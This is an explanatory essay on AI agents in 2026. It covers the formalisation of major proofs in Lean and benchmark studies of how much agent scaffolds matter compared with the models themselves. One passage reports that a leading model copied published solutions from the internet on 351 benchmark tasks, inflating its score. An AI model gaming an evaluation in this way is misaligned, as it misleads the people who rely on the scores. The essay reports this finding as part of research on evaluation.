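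The map of statements also changed the feedback the agents received. If Lean had checked only the whole theorem, it would have rejected every attempt until the last minute of the eleventh day. The agents divided the proof into thousands of statements, so Lean could check each one separately and they could build on every one that passed. They had expected one step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, mainly because a proof from a few days earlier already contained the hard part.

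Lean could not detect that an unproved statement was false, so the agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the final day. Another agent worked through a specific case that the reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. Both agents were the same kind of model, but the second caught the mistake by using a more reliable method of checking.

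The human directors supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice on priorities, but no other mathematics or Lean code. The agents still depended on other people's earlier work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

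### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, and all finite groups are built from basic pieces called finite simple groups. The proof that mathematicians have listed every finite simple group is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents to formalise the proof over 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

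People provided more of the structure here than they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the plan they gave the agents at the start, which draws on 139 papers and books. They credit 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics.

虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the project's system also found a counterexample to a key claim in a published 1986 proof. To repair the proof, the system worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem, building on ideas that Solomon had published in 1976. The checker could show that a step didn't follow, but finding another argument took mathematical knowledge.

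An earlier system with a similar design, FormaTheoria from Tsinghua University, made much less progress. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), it also kept a map of dependencies, ran tasks in parallel and recorded failed approaches. Between January and August 2026 it formalised four important theorems on the way to the classification, in about 994,000 lines, and its developers said the full proof was still very far off. Axiom announced the full proof less than two months after that report.

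Axiom's agents produced about 350 times as many lines per day, though this is a crude measure because machine-written proofs can be needlessly long. The difference shows that projects with a good checker and a map of the proof can still move at very different speeds. It is unclear how much of the extra speed came from better models, because the number of agents, the budget and the starting plan may also have differed.

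### The Riemann hypothesis

The formalisations of Fermat's theorem and the classification started from published proofs, but the Riemann hypothesis had no proof. It states that all the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude.

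Other people checked the proof within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 parts compiled successfully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent checkers accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis.

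The checkers did not score whether anyone could understand the argument. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one does not. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and doesn't cast doubt on the result, but it shows that even an excellent checker may measure only part of what people want.

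In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an earlier model, a research version of Claude, had fallen short of proving the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model also produced a proof that a computer could check, but the company did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* also stressed that the hypothesis remained open. In October, AI proved a weaker version called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts were able to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

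*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and identified the setting in number theory that resembled that problem. From there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". One difficulty was imitating a tool that works for functions but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, with about $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$, or about a thousand links for a sum of length one million.

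In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasises the months of expert guidance and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's letter supports the claim that Claude had this guidance, but only attempts without an expert could show whether Claude needed it.

The Lean checker was already available in August, so it does not explain why the hypothesis was settled in November. By then the models had improved, researchers had published new ideas, and Alpöge had found a promising direction. Nobody has repeated the work while changing only one of these factors.

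## Does changing the scaffold matter as much as changing the model?

On tasks much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, researchers can change one factor at a time by running one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold, and comparing the scores. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench or one of its successors, collections of real problems from open-source software projects. The agent edits a project's code, and hidden tests check whether the edit solves the problem.

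### Large gaps with the same model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice between leading models does. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a reduced version of SWE-bench in one scaffold and 34% in another. The same change took GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. The best of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain of 9.5 points is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six models in the standard scaffold.

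These figures come from public leaderboards, where the scaffolds differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 100 SWE-bench tasks, with three models and three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold could not shorten a long history, retry a failed tool or check the work. The improved scaffold could shorten the history and retry tools, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

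| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while models using the same scaffold differed by at most 5. Scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as models did.

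That ratio depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models because a leaderboard ranked them close together, and they made one scaffold deliberately minimal. Without that scaffold, the ratio in their table falls to about 3.3. They limit their claim to models of similar ability and do not present 7.8 as a general figure. They also count six cases in which two models swapped places when the scaffold changed, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

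*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents on software repairs, found an even larger gap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that one scaffold in that benchmark scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The adapter is the code that connects an agent to the benchmark's working environment and passes its finished edit to the scorer. A correct repair gets no credit if it never reaches the scorer, so the lower score is weak evidence of what the agent could do.

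### Why a scaffold swap needs a rerun

An agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed, because chance affects which words the model produces. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup differed by up to 6 points. If researchers run two scaffolds once each and find a gap of 4 points, they can't tell whether the gap is due to the scaffolds or to chance. Almost all the published comparisons rely on single runs, including *Harness-Bench* (2026), in which the scores of six scaffolds with the same set of models spanned 23.8 points.

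Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, then reran many of the same combinations as a control. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with special tools for searching and editing files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops when the context window is full.

They first looked at 45 hard tasks that human annotators had rated as more than an hour's work. A rerun typically changed the result on 13% of these tasks, or about six, some from failure to success and others from success to failure. Changing the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. After a change of scaffold, the agent edited nearly the same files as it did after a rerun.

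If a scaffold were especially good at certain tasks, it should win those tasks again on a second run. Liu and Han tested this with two Qwen models. On 12 tasks, two scaffolds had different results from each other in both runs. The same scaffold won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. When Liu and Han compared the two models in the same scaffold, the models' results differed in both runs on 15 tasks, and the same model won both times on 10 of them.

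However, 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore also ran four of the models on 447 easier tasks. This gave 12 comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model, and in eight of them they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. On average across the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

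The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. On the first run over the larger set, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some larger differences did hold up, but the best scaffold depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Responses hit the limit 52 times in Claude Code, which told the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was the best of the three scaffolds, solving 27 of the 45 tasks on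 both runs, compared with 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent.

The choice of scaffold often affected cost more clearly than success. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. On one run, an average attempt cost four times as much. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But shorter instructions don't always save money. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three scaffolds cost nearly the same.

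### How far apart are the models?

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in success. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.4%. The other 65% was unexplained. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so the unexplained part combines chance with any differences in how well particular tasks suited particular pairings.

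The models' share was nine times the scaffolds' share, almost the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result. But both experiments compared only three models, and such shares depend on which models and scaffolds are tested, so they don't measure how much either matters in general. In the newer experiment, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were within a point of each other on average, and the third model, Inkling, was about 8 points behind them. Without Inkling, the models' share would nearly disappear. Most scores were also above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Inkling, which had the most room, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi.

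*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) avoids the second problem because even the best systems fail most of its tasks. It reports that 12 models in one scaffold scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a range of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4.9 points across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. Liu and Han point out that these are mostly single runs. The range across 12 models will also tend to be wider than the range across five or three scaffolds because it covers more results. The 7.2-point difference is also large on such a hard test, since Claude Opus 4.7 completed about 50% more tasks in its best scaffold (20.4%) than in its worst (13.2%).

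Results outside programming are mixed. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the work of junior investment bankers, such as building financial models and presentations. Across three scaffolds, with three runs in each, Claude Opus 4.6's average score ranged from 52.9 to 53.2 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's from 54.5 to 56.7. Time varied much more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 30 minutes per task in the slowest scaffold and 16 in the fastest. But *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work in various business departments, found larger differences in scores. It ran ten models in five scaffolds under two conditions, and the typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.6 points, while the largest was 15.4. Some of this is chance, because picking the best and worst of five scores exaggerates the difference.

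Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to *Agents' Last Exam*. They analysed public results for 18 models on a range of tasks, including programming, web browsing and scientific work. After they allowed for the benchmark and the price of each run, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in results than the model did. Allowing for price favours the scaffolds, because stronger models usually cost more, so part of their advantage counts as an effect of price. Most of the scaffolds were also built for a particular benchmark and might do less well elsewhere.

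Their case is stronger for cost. On a benchmark where agents try to reproduce published scientific results, some scaffold changes cut the price about a hundredfold with the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold drop would equal about two years of progress in models.

### When the best model depends on the scaffold

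The scaffolds Liu and Han tested were about equally good. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found much larger differences when they tested four models in four scaffolds, even though they ran every task four times. The table gives average scores for two of the scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex, on two benchmarks. One consists of 45 software repairs, and the other, LOCA-Bench, of tasks that require planning over a long context.

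| | Repairs, OpenCode | Repairs, Codex | Long context, OpenCode | Long context, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 |

On the repairs, MiniMax M3 beats DeepSeek by about 31 points in OpenCode but loses by 6 in Codex. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would give a misleading ranking. A company choosing a model would need to test it in the scaffold it plans to use.

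On the long tasks, by contrast, all four models do much better in Codex, so a scaffold can also have a large advantage that doesn't depend on the model. How a scaffold manages a long history probably matters more on these tasks, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Some pairings of model and scaffold fail almost completely. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office projects that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Codex and in Pi. Nearly all the low-scoring attempts ended normally and produced a result the scorer could read. The researchers searched the records for cases where the model's reasoning announced an action but its output contained none. This happened at least once in 40.5% of the attempts in Pi, but in only 6.75% of those in Codex. Attempts with this fault also scored about the same as attempts without it, so it doesn't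 explain most of the failure.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

If a scaffold helps weak models by doing things that strong models can do for themselves, its benefit should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in public results on software repair. OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

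Hu and colleagues then tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. This is weak evidence by itself, since luck can produce differences of this size. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little, those in the middle more, and the strongest by only 0.6 points. They suggest that the weakest models can't make use of a complex scaffold and the strongest can manage without it.

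The pattern reversed on harder and less familiar work. In ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode on this task. On the full benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5. Another benchmark of varied programming tasks gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues think developers may have trained recent models specifically on software repair because it has received so much attention. The shrinking gains on repairs may therefore come from practice at that kind of task rather than greater general ability.

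They also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see which ones helped on ProgramBench. The table gives the change in score.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |

The most useful helpers studied the original program, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the finished work. General-purpose helpers for jobs such as design and testing lowered the scores. Shortening the history cut input tokens by more than half but probably removed details the model still needed.

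In one case, the agent had to rebuild jq, a program for processing data. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original program 133 times, and its version passed only 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%. Both scaffolds let the agent get accurate feedback from the original at any time, but the fuller one helped it choose more useful things to try.

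A small analysis of newer models also suggests that better models have less need for a scaffold of their own. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared 13 models in their developers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. In the generic scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. But general ability explained only about 30% of the differences between models, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same score for general ability, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

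METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether its own simple scaffolds were holding models back. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a basic loop of acting and seeing the result. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before choosing one. METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

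Developers designed Claude Code and Codex for users who check in on the work, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR also thinks its integrations with the two products are a little rough and that small changes could moderately improve their results. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

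### How training absorbs a scaffold

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, attributes the shrinking gains to models learning to do what their scaffolds used to do for them. In 2022, researchers used prompts to make models alternate between reasoning and acting. In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT let models run this kind of loop without supervision, but the models' errors added up over long tasks. By late 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason at length without special prompts. When Claude Code appeared in 2025, its model was reliable enough to control the loop. McAteer expects training to keep replacing parts of the scaffold, and engineers to keep deleting those parts.

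A model can learn to do some of what its scaffold does if developers run it inside the scaffold during reinforcement learning. For example, if running the tests before finishing leads to success, the model becomes more likely to run them without being told to. Guo and colleagues list planning, using tools, checking work and recovering from errors among the abilities that developers increasingly train into models this way.

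In a small demonstration in *BankerToolBench*, Lau and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B, a very small model, on 80 of the banking tasks and tested it on the other 20. Its score rose from 1% to 13%, and it used tools more often. The score was still low, but the gain extended to tasks the model had not trained on.

What a model learns in one scaffold may not work in another. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Models without this training varied far less across scaffolds. A model may therefore do best in its developer's scaffold because it was trained to work there, even if that scaffold is no better than others. This makes comparisons like micjm's harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies that can train a model and design its scaffold together may gain an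 advantage that outsiders can't easily copy.

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will not make scaffolds unnecessary. They note that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, and that Claude Code's developers have redesigned its parts instead of removing them. But the added complexity may bring little benefit. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, all run with the same model, in which performance did not improve significantly and token use nearly doubled. In their own tests, they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and tried a release from a year earlier. After each change, Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of the 45 hard tasks as before.

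Zhang and colleagues argue more convincingly that no improvement in the model can replace missing feedback. Training can teach a model to run tests, but the model can find out whether its latest edit passes only by running them, which requires a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they call this a personal view.

Absorption also shows that a scaffold can help training as well as substitute for it. The scaffold can first supply an ability through instructions and tools, and also provide the practice that training uses to build the ability into the weights. After that, the model no longer needs those instructions. In such cases the scaffold substituted for better training only temporarily, and developers chose to move the ability into the weights when they could.

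### Broken connections and small refinements

Most of these findings are consistent if we distinguish two jobs that scaffolds do. A scaffold connects the model to its task by letting it act, see the results and submit its work. It also guides the model with instructions, plans, special tools and helpers. If a connection is missing or broken, even an excellent model can fail completely. Once the connections work, better guidance usually helps much less, at least on software repairs.

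The adapter that raised a score from 19.1% to 73.4% repaired a connection, as did Claude Code's instruction to continue after a response hit the length limit. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold, but it has the connections that a software repair needs, since a model with a command line can read files, edit them and run tests. That is probably why much larger scaffolds barely beat it with strong models. But its results don't show that the scaffold hardly matters, because they depend on those connections.

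Small faults in a connection can also make attempts fail. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, OpenCode and Pi gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the scorer used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version and the scorer then crashed. Extra connections can inflate scores. While preparing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 tasks. When they blocked the site it had copied from, only 237 of those successes remained.

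All three scaffolds in that experiment let agents run tests, but the agents did not always do so after their final edit. When they did, their odds of success were about twice as high, even when comparing attempts of similar length in the same scaffold. The final test may not have caused the success, because an agent that is doing well may be more likely to finish with one. Still, the result suggests that once feedback is available, much depends on whether the model uses it.

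Giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

The distinction does not explain every result. OpenCode and Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 7 to 9 points on ProgramBench, although all three could run the original program. No known fault explains Codex's lead on the long-context tasks either. In both cases the tasks were long, and the agent had to decide what to examine and remember. Most of the evidence that refinements add little comes from software repair tasks, which are shorter and which recent models have probably practised a lot in training.

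## Can a weaker model with a better scaffold match a stronger one?

Several experiments have found that a weaker model in a good scaffold can outperform a stronger model in a poor one. In most of them, the stronger model had neither an equally good scaffold nor as much time and computation, so they provide less evidence about how the models compare on equal terms.

### How much training is a scaffold worth?

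Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed an exchange rate between scaffolds and training. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation $C$, and a scaffold then raises its score on a benchmark. Let $C'$ be the training computation that a similar model would need to reach the higher score without the scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is

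$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation.

Davidson and colleagues' main example of an agent scaffold is LATS, in which a model writes code, tests it, reflects on the failures and explores a branching set of alternatives. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with only a few solved examples in its prompt. They estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much computation to train GPT-4, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance by more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. With LATS, GPT-3.5 used about 80 times as much computation per problem. GPT-4 had no such scaffold, so the result shows how much LATS helped GPT-3.5, but not how the two models would compare if both used it.

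Davidson and colleagues took their data from published experiments and included methods that involve some further training. Most methods had gains above 5 and many above 20, but the gains varied greatly between tasks. A model that had learned to use tools had a gain of more than 20 on factual and arithmetic questions but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Putting solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, gave a gain of about 2 on two benchmarks and more than 26 on another.

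These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues had already found in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning helped newer models less, and developers have since trained models to reason this way without special prompts. The measure is also undefined when a scaffold makes a new kind of task possible. If a model can't run an experiment or send a message, no amount of extra training will give it these abilities, so $C'$ doesn't exist.

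### Trading size for extra computation

Training happens once, while inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers, is repeated for every question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a small model could match a larger one if the computation saved in training were used for extra inference.

Suppose the larger model has $M$ times as many weights and trains on the same text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and inference takes about two. If the training text has $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens and the model will produce $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens over its lifetime, the small model can use

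$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its normal inference before its total cost equals the larger model's. With $M=14$, a model that produces 0.16 tokens for every token of training text can use about 258 times its normal inference. One that produces 22 tokens for every training token can use only about 16 times. Extra inference is therefore most attractive for a model that people will use relatively little.

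Snell and colleagues tested this on competition maths problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model about 14 times larger. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the easier levels, the small model with extra inference generally beat the larger one, especially when expected use was light. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better, and extra inference helped the small model very little, as expected when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

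This comparison is fairer than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the total computation was equal. But the larger model answered each problem only once, while the small model had extra training. The researchers taught one copy of it to revise its answers and another to score the steps of a solution. The result shows that a developer with a fixed budget may do better with the small model, but it leaves open how well the larger model could have done with the same help.

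### Small models with generated code

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own scaffold for playing text-based games. The model was fairly capable at strategy but often broke the rules. In an earlier chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of its losses.

For each game, the model wrote code that checked whether a proposed move was legal. An outer program ran the code in the game, collected up to five failed moves with their error messages, and gave them to the model to revise the code. The program also kept several versions of the code and chose which to develop further. After an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, the code allowed only legal moves in tests on all 145 games. During play, the scaffold rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for another move.

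In 16 two-player games, Flash with this scaffold won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. In 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone. Pro had the same prompt but no code to check its moves, so the experiment did not measure how far ahead Pro would have been with an equal scaffold.

Lou and colleagues then had Flash write code that chose the moves without calling a model during play. This code averaged 0.870 in the one-player games, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in only three. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs, including some at a lower setting, cost about $640. But the code went through about 89 rounds of practice and revision per game, with a separate search for each game, while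 GPT-5.2 had no practice. The system had in effect learned to play each game and stored what it learned in a program, so Flash itself was no better at the next game.

### Small models on a laptop

Wang and Huang (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Mingbird* because they ran every model in every scaffold. Mingbird is a scaffold for small models that run on a personal computer. Its main feature is a set of checks on the agent's files. If the model tries to end the task while a required file is missing or a test is failing, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

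Wang and Huang gave each combination 18 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or fixing a bug, with the same time limit. The table gives average scores out of 1 for models with about 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion weights.

| Scaffold | 2 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
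| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

The smallest model in Mingbird beat the largest model in Goose but not in OpenCode. When both had Mingbird, the largest model was still ahead by 0.12. (The largest model's score in agent-mini reflects a technical failure, since most of its runs ended within seconds.)

Much of the small model's improvement came from getting it to do the work at all. With the other three scaffolds, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes. In a separate experiment on 18 new tasks, turning off five of Mingbird's six completion checks lowered the small model's average score from 0.861 to 0.710. Telling the model in the prompt to check its files before finishing did not have the same effect as running the checks. In another test, when all the scaffolds received this instruction, Mingbird's lead over Goose was 0.520,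 compared with 0.518 without it.

Wang and Huang wrote the 18 tasks themselves, and Mingbird's advantage was smaller on an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks. A model with 4 billion weights scored 0.856 on that benchmark in Mingbird, 0.791 in the benchmark's own scaffold and 0.737 in OpenCode. Later versions of Mingbird had more features but did not do better. On nine of the original tasks, the smallest model scored 0.914 in the version from the main experiment and 0.788 in a later one.

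### Who supplies the ability?

According to Wang and Huang, Mingbird adds knowledge of how to carry out a task, such as how to tell when a claim to have finished is false. A large model supplies much of this knowledge itself, but in Mingbird two engineers supplied it in about 12,000 lines of code. A small model in such a scaffold therefore depends on what people have already learned.

The case for substitution would be stronger if models could design good scaffolds for themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, using a coding agent that edits its own code. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its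 code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and archives it if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, with its weights fixed, the system raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another programming benchmark. It did worse when the original agent did all the editing, which suggests that improved agents were also better at making improvements. It also did worse without the archive. However, the first agent was deliberately basic, so part of the gain may have come from catching up with what human designers already knew. The system also could not change the rules for selecting and archiving agents, which people had written.

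In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to design scaffolds for other models. The model, Claude Opus 4.6 working in Claude Code, had access to a folder with the code, scores and full records of every scaffold tried so far. It investigated why earlier scaffolds had failed, wrote new ones and ran them on a set of practice tasks. The results went into the folder for the next round.

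One task was to classify legal cases, medical symptoms and chemical reactions after seeing labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 48.6% with the best scaffold from this search, compared with 40.9% with the best one that people had designed. Most of the gain came from the legal cases, and there was none on the chemical reactions. Access to the full records was essential. With it, the scaffolds that Opus wrote had a median score of 50.0% on the practice tasks, compared with 34.6% when it saw only the earlier code and scores, and 34.9% when it also saw written summaries.

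The search for classification scaffolds started from existing human designs, and Opus did the diagnosis and programming. The weaker model therefore benefited from the work of people and a stronger model. This can be worthwhile because a scaffold is reusable. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that a single scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search. But they think their method became practical only when coding agents improved in early 2026. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) likewise finds that newer models are generally better at improving scaffolds, so progress in scaffolds partly depends on progress in models.

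Training can also give a small model some of this ability. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold. The model achieved results comparable to Meta-Harness on the classification task without a stronger model to write the scaffold, but training had changed its weights.

### Do the improvements carry over to new tasks?

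Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could build scaffolds and then improve them in ways that helped on unfamiliar problems. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a coloured grid, in which the agent has to discover the rules, controls and goal by experimenting. The agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human. If a level takes a person 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent earns 25 points out of 100 for that level.

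Each model built a scaffold for itself, played five practice games, and revised its code twice using the records of its play. Lehmann and Vahdati held out another 20 games. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each. The 27 attempts produced three scaffolds each, and testing all 81 on all 25 games took 2,025 evaluations.

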